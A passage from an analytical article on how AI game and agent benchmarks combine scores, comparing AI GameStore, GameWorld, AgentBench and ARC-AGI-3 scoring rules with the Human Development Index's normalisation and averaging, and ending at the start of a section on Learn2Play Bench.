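Ying and colleagues express each result as a percentage of the median human score, clip it, and take the geometric mean over all the games. One very high result cannot dominate this average as it did in Atari. But a single zero would make the whole average zero, so a complete failure has to count as some small positive number. If a model fails completely at 30 of the 100 games, making that number ten times smaller halves its aggregate score.

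The seven models, all from 2025, scored far below the human level of 100:

| Model | All 100 games | 10 public games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8.26 | 6.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.74 | 5.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.49 | 8.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.07 | 6.27 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.13 | 5.01 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.91 | 4.74 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 4.68 | 2.53 |

GPT-5.2 leads over all 100 games, and Gemini 2.5 Pro leads over the ten released publicly. Another table in the paper labels the ten-game figures as results for all 100, so a reader who relied on it would pick the wrong leader. The error is clear from the 95% intervals, which should be wider for fewer games. Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval is 4.08 to 18.87 for the mislabelled score and 5.36 to 10.28 for the score over 100 games.

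Ying and colleagues call the ten public games a close stand-in for the full set. That is reasonable for the general level of the scores, but not for the abilities the games test, because the average planning demand is 2.20 in the public games and 0.95 in the full set.

A revision on 20 November 2026 added the reliability figures and several other checks. In one check, the agent program Claude Code, running the newer Claude Opus 4.6, scored 12.46 on the ten public games, about twice the 5.91 that Claude Opus 4.5 scored in the standard setup. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that better software around a model can raise its score. But the model also changed, so the comparison can't show which change helped. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 on these games also extends to 16.90, which is above Claude Code's score.

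### Which ability failed?

Suppose a game requires a model to see the board and plan its moves, and the model's score is its vision ability multiplied by its planning ability. A score of 0.1 could mean perfect vision and poor planning (1 × 0.1), the reverse, or weakness in both (about 0.32 × 0.32). The demand ratings describe only what the game requires, so they can't distinguish these three cases.

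Water Sort is the rubric's example of a game with a planning demand of 3. GPT-5.2 kept trying to pour liquid onto a different colour, even though the rules forbid it and its earlier attempts had failed. Models also sometimes mistook a half-full tube for an empty one. A model with either problem will get a low score however well it can plan, so counting that score towards planning would be misleading.

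Ying and colleagues tried to separate the abilities with a regression, which estimates how much the score changes with each demand while holding the others constant. They found that the result was not robust, because the suite has only 100 games and few of them test some of the abilities. Their fallback is to group games by the ability with the highest rating. The table shows the geometric mean of the models' scores in each group, for 98 of the games:

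| Highest-rated ability | Games | Models' score (% of human) |
|---|---|---|
| Visual processing | 17 | 15.51 |
| Spatial-temporal coordination | 38 | 8.33 |
| Physical reasoning | 6 | 6.94 |
| World-model learning | 3 | 4.24 |
| Planning | 4 | 3.59 |
| Social reasoning | 1 | 3.39 |
| No single highest | 29 | 4.72 |

The grouping is easy to follow, but it ignores most of the ratings. A game rated 3 for vision and 2 for planning counts only as a vision game. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that a model can fail a game because of a lower-rated ability, and they call these averages descriptive. The social reasoning score comes from a single game.

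The evidence on memory is even thinner. The paper names memory among the models' main weaknesses, but no game has memory as its single highest demand. The memory ratings average 0.20 over 100 games, or about 20 points in total, so at most 20 games can need any memory and at most six can need it at level 3 or above. The rubric's example for level 5 is a role-playing game in which information from hours earlier still matters, which no two-minute game can test.

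This imbalance also affects the aggregate score because every game has the same weight. Vision or coordination is the highest demand in 55 of the 69 games that have one. The geometric mean over those 69 games is 8.7% of human level. Giving each of the six abilities equal weight would lower it to 6.0%, but then the one social game would count as much as all 38 coordination games combined. Neither weighting is satisfactory, and only adding more games of the rare kinds would help.

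Models came close to human level only in games that placed a high demand on one ability, and their scores fell sharply as games placed high demands on more abilities. Ying and colleagues conclude that success also requires integrating abilities. That may be true, but the same pattern would appear if a game's score were the product of the model's scores on each ability it needs. A model half as good as a human at every ability would then score 50% in a game that needs one, 25% with two and 12.5% with three, without any special difficulty in combining them.

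They did test whether slow or clumsy control explains the gap. The models still scored only 5.9% to 8.2% in games with a coordination demand of 2 or less, so poor control alone can't account for it. This check was possible because many games need little coordination. It would be harder to do for vision, which has an average demand of 2.23, because games that don't demand it are much rarer.

The November revision also compares the ability scores with established tests. Across the seven models, the planning score has a rank correlation of 0.82 with Blocksworld, a planning test, and the visual processing score has a rank correlation of 0.89 with MMMU, a test with images. The correlations are lowest for memory (0.70) and world-model learning (0.66), and with only seven models, neither is statistically significant at the 5% level.

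Even the high correlations are weak evidence that the abilities are separate, because if some models are better at everything, any ability score will correlate with any test. The overall score correlates at 0.94 with a general index of model intelligence, which is higher than the correlation for any of the six matched pairs. It would be more convincing if the planning score correlated more strongly with planning tests than with image tests, but the published comparison covers only the matching pairs.

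Changing one demand at a time would be more direct. Ying and colleagues had two students propose new versions of 30 games, though they did not use these to evaluate models. In one game, a mouse collects cheese while a cat patrols a platform. In the new version, the cat chases the mouse when the mouse is in sight. A model's scores on the two versions could be compared with the same graphics and controls. But this change raises the demand on both social reasoning and planning, so a lower score would have two possible causes.

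### Genres instead of abilities

*GameWorld*, from April 2026, groups its 34 browser games by genre: eight runners, eight platformers, seven arcade games, seven puzzles and four simulations. Each game has five tasks, for a total of 170. People can check that Flappy Bird is a runner by looking at it. The label describes the game, so a low runner score means only that the model did badly at runners.

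Every task has two scores, success and progress. Success is 1 if the model reaches the target and 0 otherwise. Progress gives partial credit for how close the model came to the target at its best point. In one Minecraft-style task, a model collected 90% of the required resources before its 100 actions ran out, so it scored 0.9 for progress and 0 for success.

| | Success (%) | Progress (%) |
|---|---|---|
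| Expert human | 77.1 | 82.6 |
| Novice human | 55.3 | 64.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21.2 | 41.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.6 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12.4 | 30.6 |

The novice reached the target 2.6 times as often as Gemini 3 Flash, the best model, but made only 1.5 times as much progress. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on which score is reported. Each human row comes from one computer-science student, so the human scores are rough guides at best.

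Progress also barely separates strong models from weak ones in some genres. In runner games, every model scored between 49% and 56%, and Qwen3-VL-30B, last overall, was within two points of GPT-5.2. As with Minecraft in *SmartPlay*, a score for random play would show how much of that progress requires skill.

Grouping tasks by genre avoids the mapping problem but not the weighting problem. Because the overall score averages all tasks, runners count for 24% and simulations for 12%. With these weights, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a higher progress score than ByteDance's Seed-1.8, 39.3 to 39.0. If each genre counted equally, Seed-1.8 would lead 37.4 to 37.1. Neither lead means much, since repeating the whole benchmark with two Qwen models changed their progress scores by about half a point to a point.

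A genre average doesn't show why a model failed. The puzzle genre includes Wordle, a word game, and Stack, where the player must drop a moving block at the right moment. A model with poor timing and a model with a poor vocabulary could get the same puzzle score for unrelated reasons. *GameWorld* acknowledges this limit and adds a second grouping, by the main bottleneck, with five levels from basic control and timing to managing an open world. Stack joins Breakout in the first level. In this grouping, models do best at symbolic strategy and fast reactions and worst at basic timing and open-world tasks.

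The new grouping is useful because it shows a weakness in basic timing that the genres had hidden. But it is still based on judgements about what each game tests, this time without ratings or a measure of agreement. The basic-timing level contains only three games, and its description lists three possible causes of failure: perception, timing, and connecting what the model sees to the right action.

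*GameWorld* gets firmer answers by changing the setup or counting specific errors. To test whether models fail because they forget recent moves, it gave Qwen3-VL-235B a record of the last two rounds of play. The model's progress rose from 30.0% to 30.6% with game-specific commands and fell from 30.3% to 28.7% with direct mouse and keyboard control. *GameWorld* also counted invalid commands, which made up less than 0.5% of actions in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and control method. In those 16, invalid commands explain almost none of the gap to human players.

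## The Human Development Index: decades of argument over the same kind of formula

The Human Development Index (HDI) ranks countries by health, education and income. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published it since 1990 as an alternative to ranking them by income alone. Its designers faced the same problem as the designers of a game suite, because years of life, years of school and dollars have no common unit. They also used min–max normalisation and then averaged the results. Economists have argued about the formula ever since, so the weaknesses of this kind of formula are better documented for the HDI than anywhere in AI.

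### From four statistics to one number

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) give these bounds:

| Indicator | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth (years) | 20 | 85 |
| Expected years of schooling, for a child starting school | 0 | 18 |
| Mean years of schooling, for adults | 0 | 15 |
| National income per person (2021 dollars, adjusted for prices) | 100 | 75,000 |

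Each bound has a stated reason. The minimum life expectancy is 20 years because no country had a lower one in the 20th century. The maximum for expected schooling is 18 years because that is enough for a master's degree in most countries. The minimum income is only $100 because official data miss much of what people in very poor economies grow or make for themselves.

UNDP takes the logarithm of income and of both income bounds before normalising, on the grounds that each extra dollar does less to expand what people are able to do. Doubling a country's income therefore adds about 0.10 to its income index, whether the income rises from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $30,000 to $60,000. The two schooling indices are averaged into one education index, and the HDI is the geometric mean of the three results:

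HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) came out on 1 December. Open Magazine's *What Does India’s New HDI Status Mean?* (2026) lists India's figures from it: a life expectancy of 72.5, 13 expected and 7.3 mean years of schooling, and an income of $10,332. With the bounds above, the calculation is:

- Health: (72.5 − 20) / 65 = 0.808
- Education: (13/18 + 7.3/15) / 2 = 0.604
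- Income: (ln 10,332 − ln 100) / (ln 75,000 − ln 100) = 0.701
- HDI: (0.808 × 0.604 × 0.701)^(1/3) = 0.699

The published value is 0.700, and rounding in the four inputs can account for the difference. But 0.700 is the threshold for "high human development", which India has now reached for the first time. For India, 0.001 on the index corresponds to about 12 weeks of life expectancy or $200 of income per person, so putting a country at 0.699 and one at 0.700 in different categories gives almost no information about how they differ.

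### Observed bounds and fixed bounds

In 1990 UNDP used the lowest and highest values in that year's data as its bounds. For life expectancy these were 41.8 and 78.4 years, so a country at 60 scored 0.50. If the leading country had then gained two years, the country at 60 would have dropped to 0.47 without any change in its own life expectancy. Comparing scores over time therefore made little sense. *PuzzlePlex* has the same problem when a new record lowers every other model's score.

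UNDP switched to fixed bounds in 1994, such as 25 and 85 years for life expectancy. In 2010 it went back to observed maximums, using the highest values since 1980, and in 2014 it returned to fixed maximums.

Fixed maximums have their own drawback, because countries eventually pass them. Nine countries had incomes above $75,000 in 2023, and UNDP counts all of them as having exactly $75,000. Singapore's income was $111,239, so it could have fallen by almost a third without changing the country's HDI. A game suite with a fixed target will lose information at the top in the same way unless its maintainers raise the target and recalculate every old score.

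### Arithmetic and geometric means

Until 2010 the HDI was an arithmetic mean of its components, so a gain of 0.1 in income could offset a loss of 0.1 in health, however bad a country's health already was. Economists call this perfect substitutability, and UNDP adopted the geometric mean to avoid it. In a geometric mean, equal percentage changes have equal effects, so raising one component from 0.1 to 0.11 has the same effect as raising another from 0.9 to 0.99.

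For most countries the change makes little difference, because countries with good health usually have good schools and high incomes too. Kuwait is an exception. The figures for 2023 in UNDP's *Human Development Index and its components* show a long life expectancy and a high income, but its adults have only 7.6 years of schooling on average. Türkiye is more even:

| | Health | Education | Income | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
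|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 0.929 | 0.695 | 0.958 | 0.861 | 0.852 |
| Türkiye | 0.880 | 0.800 | 0.883 | 0.854 | 0.853 |

Kuwait would be ahead under the old rule and is one place behind under the current one.

Models are often far more uneven than countries. Suppose a model scores 0.9 in two games and the result in the third varies:

| Third game | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
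| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

With 0.1 in the third game, this model has a higher arithmetic mean than a rival that scores 0.6 in all three games, but a much lower geometric mean. The geometric means in the last rows are harder to defend. Scores of 0.1 and 0.01 may both mean that the model can barely play, yet dropping from one to the other cuts the geometric mean by more than half. With a zero in the third game, the model's geometric mean is zero, the same as that of a model that fails at everything.

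UNDP's inequality-adjusted HDI measures inequality in schooling among a country's adults as 1 minus the ratio of the geometric mean to the arithmetic mean. A single adult with no schooling would make the geometric mean zero, so UNDP first adds one year to everybody's schooling. Take two adults with 0 and 8 years. Adding one year gives 1 and 9, with a geometric mean of 3, an arithmetic mean of 5 and an inequality of 0.40. Adding a tenth of a year instead gives an inequality of 0.78. Any game suite that replaces zeros with a small positive number, as AI GameStore does, makes the same kind of choice.

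A lower bound set too close to the data causes a similar problem. The income minimum in 2010 was $163, Zimbabwe's income in 2008. Zimbabwe's income in 2010 was $176, so its income index was only about 0.01 and its HDI of 0.140 was the lowest in the world. Lowering the minimum to $100 would have nearly doubled that HDI.

Within education, UNDP uses an arithmetic mean rather than a geometric one. Many developing countries have adults with little schooling but are now trying to get every child into school, and UNDP thinks children's expected schooling should be able to make up for adults' lack of it. In Benin, children can expect 10.4 years of schooling, while adults average 3.2. A geometric mean of the two schooling indices would lower Benin's HDI from 0.515 to 0.495. The same index can therefore allow more compensation between some components than others. A game suite might reasonably let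 two similar board games compensate for each other but allow less compensation between board games and negotiation.

### What is a year of life worth?

Any formula that combines income with life expectancy implies a rate of exchange between them. The economist Martin Ravallion calculated this rate for the new HDI in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2010). In Zimbabwe, an extra 51 cents of income would raise the HDI as much as one more year of life expectancy, while in Qatar it would take nearly $9,000.

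The calculation is short. One more year raises the health index by a fraction 1 / (L − 20), where L is life expectancy. One more dollar raises the income index by a fraction 1 / (Y × ln(Y / minimum)), where Y is income. Dividing the first by the second gives

value of a year = Y × ln(Y / minimum) / (L − 20)

With Zimbabwe's income of $176, the minimum of $163 and a life expectancy of 47, this comes to about 50 cents, or 0.3% of that income. Ravallion pointed out that a poor country's HDI could rise with a little economic growth even while its health system was collapsing. He thought the formula overvalued schooling, putting it at many times its economic return.

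The extreme figure for Zimbabwe owes a lot to the lower bound. With a minimum of $100 it would have been about $3.70. Today's bounds and the 2023 data give a less shocking picture:

| | Income per person | Life expectancy | Implied value of one year | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Sudan | $688 | 57.6 | $35 | 5% |
| Zimbabwe | $3,511 | 62.8 | $292 | 8% |
| India | $9,047 | 72.0 | $784 | 9% |
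| Iceland | $69,117 | 82.7 | $7,208 | 10% |

In the HDI, a year of life in Iceland is still worth about 200 times as much as one in South Sudan. Most of that gap comes from taking the logarithm of income. With today's bounds and an arithmetic mean, a year of life would be worth about 10% of income in every country, so the dollar values would differ as much as incomes do, by a factor of 100. The geometric mean doubles the gap because South Sudan's income index is much lower than its health index, and a geometric mean rises most when the lowest index improves.

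Jeni Klugman, Francisco Rodríguez and Hyung-Jin Choi, who had worked on the 2010 index, replied to Ravallion in *The HDI 2010* (2011). They argued that the HDI measures capabilities (what people are able to do and be) and that Ravallion was reading it as a measure of welfare. Income is in the index only as a means to other capabilities. An extra dollar expands those capabilities far more in a poor country, so less extra income is needed there to raise the index as much as an extra year of life does. On this view, the dollar figures do not show what a life is worth or how a government should spend its budget.

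That is a good answer to the charge that UNDP puts a lower value on the lives of the poor. It answers Ravallion's other point less well, since a reader who sees a country's HDI go up will assume that things there have improved, whatever the index is meant to measure. Ravallion also suggested an alternative, an index devised by the economist Satya Chakravarty that raises each normalised component to a power below 1 and then takes the arithmetic mean. Extra gains still count for less as a component rises, but a low value in one component no longer reduces the value of gains in the others.

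Few designers of game suites publish exchange rates like these, though they are easy to calculate. If a model scores 0.05 in one game and 0.8 in another, a small improvement in the first raises an equally weighted geometric mean 16 times as much as an equal improvement in the second. With an equally weighted arithmetic mean, both improvements raise the aggregate by the same amount.

### One-third each, in name

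Health, education and income have equal nominal weights in the HDI, but their effective weights differ. Because the HDI is a product, the logarithm of the ratio between two countries' scores splits exactly into a part for each component. In UNDP's average figures, education accounts for 48% of the gap between countries with very high human development (HDI 0.914) and those with low human development (0.515), income for 35% and health for 17%.

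Health counts for so little in this comparison because its minimum, a life expectancy of 20 years, is far below that of any real country. The lowest life expectancy in 2023 was Nigeria's 54.5 years, so every health index was above 0.5, while Mali's education index was 0.25. UNDP justifies the 20-year minimum by 20th-century history. Raising it to 50 years would about double the share of health, to 32%, close to its nominal third.

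Paruolo and colleagues, whose example of a university dean appeared earlier, propose a more general measure. They take the correlation ratio, which the statistician Karl Pearson introduced in the early 1900s:

importance of component i = Var(E[S | x_i]) / Var(S)

Here S is the aggregate score and E[S | x_i] is its average among countries with the same value of component i. The ratio is the share of the variation in S predictable from component i alone. If the relation is a straight line, the ratio equals the squared correlation. It also works for curved relations, which matters for formulas with logarithms and products.

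They applied it to five indices, including the HDI and two well-known university rankings. In many cases a component's actual importance differed greatly from its declared importance. Often no set of nonnegative weights summing to 1 could fix this.

For example, suppose two games have the same spread of scores and a correlation of 0.9, and a designer wants the first to be a quarter as important as the second. Even with a weight of zero on the first game, its squared correlation with the total is 0.81, against 1 for the second, so the designer can't get close to a quarter. When games are this closely correlated, the declared weights also affect the ranking less than people who argue about them assume.

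However, the correlation ratio does not show causation. A game with zero weight can have a high ratio, even though training a model on that game alone would not raise the model's aggregate score. The exchange rates are a better guide to the effects of training on a particular game.

### Penalties for unbalanced scores

The OECD handbook, written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that weights in a weighted sum set how much of one indicator makes up for a shortfall in another. Designers who want weights to express importance therefore need a method that does not allow this compensation. The handbook notes that the geometric mean, which allows some compensation, gives countries more reason to improve their weakest area. It also advises checking for highly correlated indicators, which may count the same thing twice.

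Another halfway option is to keep the arithmetic mean and subtract a penalty for imbalance. The Italian statisticians Matteo Mazziotta and Adriano Pareto proposed this form:

score = M − S² / M

M is the mean of a country's normalised components and S² is their variance. A country with equal components has no variance, so it receives no penalty. Unlike the geometric mean, this formula doesn't automatically give a score of zero when one component is zero. A model with component scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 has a mean of 0.60 and a variance of 0.18, so it scores 0.30.

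The size of the penalty depends on the scale. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mazziotta and Pareto's original version instead gives every component a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and a later one uses a scale from 70 to 130. On the later scale, the same scores become 124, 124 and 76, and the result is 103.3, which is equivalent to 0.55 on the 0 to 1 scale. A model that scored 0.5 in every game would therefore rank above this one on the 0 to 1 scale and below it on the 70 to 130 scale. Anyone who uses the formula for a game suite needs to use its scale as well, or decide how severe the penalty should be.

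### Countries and models

All this arithmetic applies to games, but the HDI has advantages that a game suite lacks. It covers 193 countries, enough to estimate spreads and correlations with some confidence. AI GameStore tested seven models, and adding two or three more could change the effective weight of every game. National statistics also never get close to zero on today's bounds, but models often score zero in a game, sometimes only because they formatted their moves incorrectly.

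The larger difference is that a government can't tailor its country's results to the index. India's life expectancy rose by 3.2 years between 2015 and 2025, and the average schooling of adults changes only as younger generations replace older ones. A developer can train a model on a particular game within days, compare several versions and publish the best.

The choice of mean influences what developers work on. The geometric mean is meant to reward balance, but it also makes tuning for the weakest game the most effective way to raise the aggregate. If a model scores 0.05 in one of ten games and 0.8 in another, doubling the weak score to 0.10 raises the geometric mean by 7%, while raising the strong score to a perfect 1 raises it by 2%. Under an arithmetic mean, perfecting the strong game adds four times as much as doubling the weak score.

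That incentive is mostly harmless for a country. If a government raises its HDI by helping people live longer, it has achieved one of the goals the index was meant to track. A model's Tetris score, by contrast, is useful only as evidence of an ability that should also show up elsewhere, and training on Tetris can raise the score without improving that ability.

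## AgentBench, ARC-AGI-3 and Learn2Play Bench: giving harder tasks more weight

The HDI gives its three components equal nominal weight. Some agent benchmarks instead give harder tasks more weight, to keep tasks that nearly every model can do from deciding the ranking. To measure difficulty, AgentBench uses the average score of the first models tested, ARC-AGI-3 uses the order of the levels within a game, and Learn2Play Bench uses a trial run with several agents.

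### AgentBench: dividing by the average score

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 language models on eight tasks. Three are games: a card game, puzzles in which the model reconstructs a story by asking yes-or-no questions, and chores in a simulated house. The others involve operating systems, databases, a knowledge graph (a large network of linked facts), web shopping and web browsing.

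All eight tasks have scores from 0 to 100, but the models averaged 30.7 in web shopping and only 3.5 in the puzzles. In a plain average, shopping would supply 28% of a typical model's points and the puzzles 3%. Liu and colleagues therefore divide each score by the average for that task before averaging:

overall score = average over the eight tasks of (model's score / average score of the 27 models)

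A model that is average at everything gets 1. GPT-4 led with 4.01, which the published task scores reproduce:

| Task | Average of 27 models | GPT-4 | GPT-4 / average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 10.8 | 42.4 | 3.93 |
| Database | 13.0 | 32.0 | 2.46 |
| Knowledge graph | 13.9 | 58.8 | 4.23 |
| Card game | 12.0 | 74.5 | 6.21 |
| Puzzles | 3.5 | 16.6 | 4.74 |
| Household | 13.0 | 78.0 | 6.00 |
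| Web shopping | 30.7 | 61.1 | 1.99 |
| Web browsing | 11.6 | 29.0 | 2.50 |
| Mean | | | 4.01 |

Dividing by the average gives each task a weight of one over its average score, so a point in the puzzles is worth almost nine times as much as a point in web shopping. This weighting can change which of two models ranks higher. Google's chat-bison has a higher plain average than Anthropic's claude-instant, 20.5 to 19.7, but claude-instant has the higher published score, 1.60 to 1.39. Its 8-point lead in the puzzles adds 0.29 to its published score, which is more than the 0.21 gap between the two models.

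The puzzle test also has only 50 items, compared with 200 for shopping. Fully solving one more puzzle raises the overall score 35 times as much as completing one more shopping task. Eleven of the 27 models scored zero on the puzzles, and the order of the rest looks erratic. For example, Vicuna-7b scored 6.4, while the much larger Vicuna-33b scored 1.0. The puzzles account for about 40% of Vicuna-7b's overall score.

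Liu and colleagues kept the weights fixed for later models, so that new scores would stay comparable with old ones. But the weights still depend on which models happened to be in the first test. Nineteen of the 27 were open models, most of them weak. Recalculating the weights from the eight commercial models alone reverses the order of second, third and fourth place:

| | Weights from all 27 models | Weights from 8 commercial models |
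|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.01 | 1.83 |
| Claude 2 | 2.49 | 1.07 |
| Claude 1.3 | 2.44 | 1.12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.32 | 1.14 |

Including the open models changed the task weights without changing any model's answers. The open models did especially badly at household chores, which cut the average there from 36.3 to 13.0 and nearly tripled the weight of each point. They did less badly at web browsing, where the weight of each point rose by only about a third. This helped Claude 2, which scored 54 on household chores and 0 on browsing, and hurt GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 16 and 20.

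The method breaks down as the average approaches zero. If one of 27 models scores 2 in a task and the others score 0, the average is 2/27 and that model's ratio is 27, the same as if it had scored 100. The task then adds 3.4 to the model's overall score, which is nearly as much as GPT-4's overall score from all eight tasks. If every model scores zero, the weight is undefined.

Fixed weights also become less suitable as models improve, because they make the tasks contribute equally only for the average model of 2023. A model that scored 100 in every task would get an overall score of 10.1, of which 35% would come from the puzzles and 4% from web shopping.

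### ARC-AGI-3: counting actions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Each game appears on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. People and models get no instructions, so they have to discover the controls, the rules and how to win. Twenty-five games are public, and the official scores for commercial models come from 55 others.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, names four abilities that the games test:

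- exploration
- modelling, which means working out how the game behaves
- goal-setting
- planning and execution

For ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation chose to use one measure, the number of actions a player needs on first meeting a game, to cover abilities such as working out a goal and planning how to reach it. Only moves that affect the game count, so thinking doesn't add to the total. A low score shows which levels a model got stuck on, but not whether it failed to work out the goal or to plan a route to it.

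ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the current rule. For each level, the human reference h is the median number of actions among first-time players who completed it. With an even number of players, it is the slower of the two in the middle. If the model completes the level in a actions, then

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

An unfinished level scores 0. Level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2 and so on, and a game's score is the weighted average of its level scores. That score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so no game can score above 100%. The total score is the unweighted average of the game scores.

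(The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* squares the cap too, which would allow 1.32. The paper's own text and the documentation put the maximum at 1.15, as does *VISTA* (2026), which describes the official scoring program.)

Take an invented game with six levels, the minimum in the real ones:

| Level (= weight) | Human reference | Model's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
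| 2 | 15 | 15 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | 40 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 6 | 50 | not completed | 0 | 0 |
| Total: 21 | | | | 9.90 |

The game score is 9.90 / 21 = 47%. On levels 3 and 4, the model took twice as many actions as the human reference, so it got a quarter of the credit for each. Without squaring, it would have got half the credit for each and a game score of 55%.

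A model that finished all six levels using twice as many actions as the human reference would score 25%. A model that matched the human reference on the first three levels and then got stuck would score 6/21, or 29%. The rule thus ranks the second model higher, even though it finished only half the levels.

ARC Prize squares the ratio because half credit for twice the actions would not separate near-human play clearly enough from much worse play. It also wants to discount brute force, where a model tries moves until something works. Each extra action lowers the score most when play is close to the human level. With a reference of 10 actions, the 11th action lowers the score by 17 percentage points, and the 31st lowers it by 0.7.

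Exploration is one of the four abilities, yet exploratory moves count against the model. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists this "quadratic exploration penalty" among the benchmark's features. The human reference players also had to explore, so a model loses credit only if it needs more actions overall than they did.

### Later levels and their human references

The first level gets less weight because it is a tutorial that a model may complete by luck. Scoring each level separately stops long levels from dominating the game's score. In the public game vc33, level 6 takes about 50 actions and level 1 fewer than five, so an action count over the whole game would mostly reflect level 6.

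But level number is only a rough measure of difficulty. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports how people did on the public games. In the six-level game cd82, everyone who got past level 2 finished the game, yet levels 3 to 6 have 86% of the weight.

The level with the most weight can also have the weakest human reference, because the reference is based only on people who completed that level. Two of the 12 people who played sp80 finished it. Under the current rule, the slower of those two is the reference for the last level, which has 29% of the game's weight.

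The current reference dates from 14 April 2026, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). At launch in March, the reference was the second-best of about ten players and the maximum level score was 1.0, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported. ARC Prize found that in at least one level an unlucky early choice could rule out the shortest solution, so matching such a strict reference depended partly on luck. With the maximum at 1.0, a player who beat the reference by a wide margin on every level but one still ended below 100%. ARC Prize estimated that changing the reference and the maximum raised scores by about half a percentage point.

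The higher cap lets strong results on some levels make up for a weak result on another. Suppose a model takes twice the human number of actions on level 3 of 6 and at least 7% fewer than the human number on all the others. Its weighted average is (3 × 0.25 + 18 × 1.15) / 21 = 1.02, which counts as 100%. So a model can get a perfect score without matching human efficiency on every level, although ARC Prize describes a perfect score as requiring this.

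### Critics of the rule

People objected to the original rule on the day of its release. In lairv's Hacker News thread *ARC-AGI-3*, one commenter passed on a list of complaints that included a rough estimate that an ordinary person would score 0.6 × (1/1.5)² = 27%, assuming they solve 60% of levels and take 1.5 times as many actions as the second-best player. Another complained that a score of 5% could mean almost anything.

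The second complaint is right, because very different results can get nearly the same total. In a six-level game, a model that matches people on the tutorial level and then fails the rest scores 4.8%. A model that completes every level but takes 4.5 times as many actions as people on each one scores 4.9%.

Chollet replied in the thread that the rule is meant to discount brute force and reward solving harder levels. He called it "pretty standard" because it follows a robotics measure, Success weighted by Path Length. That measure multiplies success by the ratio of the shortest path to the path taken but doesn't square the ratio, so the comparison doesn't justify the squaring, which critics disliked most. Chollet also said that the human reference was easy to reach because the roughly 500 participants were members of the public, not experts.

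Changing the reference from the second-best player to the median answered part of the criticism. momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, still objected that the revised rule is most informative about models close to human level, because it uses squaring and weights the last levels heavily. momom2 also estimated from ARC Prize's graphs that the average person would score between 40% and 80%. The estimate is loose but fits the public data, in which 145 of the 342 recorded attempts at the public games (42%) ended with the game solved. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people solved each one.

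ARC Prize also stops a model on a level after five times the human number of actions. A model stopped on level 2 never reaches the later levels, where it might have done better. ARC Prize considers the effect of stopping negligible, since a level finished that slowly would earn at most 4%, but this accounts only for the level where the model was stopped.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

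No model reached 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Results* shows how quickly that changed:

| Model | Release or listing | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March (launch) | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 | July | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | September | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 72.44% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 97.72% |
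| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 100.00% |

These scores were not all measured under the same test conditions. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and sends the model's moves back. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. GPT-6 Astra at maximum reasoning effort scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter.

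The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol mixed two kinds of result. OpenAI had already objected to the generic harness in July, in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*. Chollet replied, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that he accepts general settings open to every customer but not harnesses built for the benchmark. He acknowledged that different settings make comparisons less even. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result.

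Of the 19 ARC-AGI-3 scores in the results list, six are above 96% and ten are at or below about 10%. Those ten models scored from 53% to 93% on ARC-AGI-2, an older test with static puzzles. This supports momom2's view that the newer score provides little information about models well below human level, though the scores come from different harnesses, which makes the evidence less clear. Squaring may not be the main reason the scores cluster at the two ends of the scale. ARC Prize had expected models to use far more actions than people when solving games, but found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

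The scale now has the same problem at the top. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human reference on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer per level on average. A level score reaches its maximum at 7% fewer actions than the reference, so it doesn't reflect any further improvement. *VISTA* reports total actions alongside the score for this reason. ARC Prize does not regard the near-perfect result as proof of human-level general intelligence, because the games are small and have fixed rules and goals.

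### Learn2Play Bench: five games for half the score

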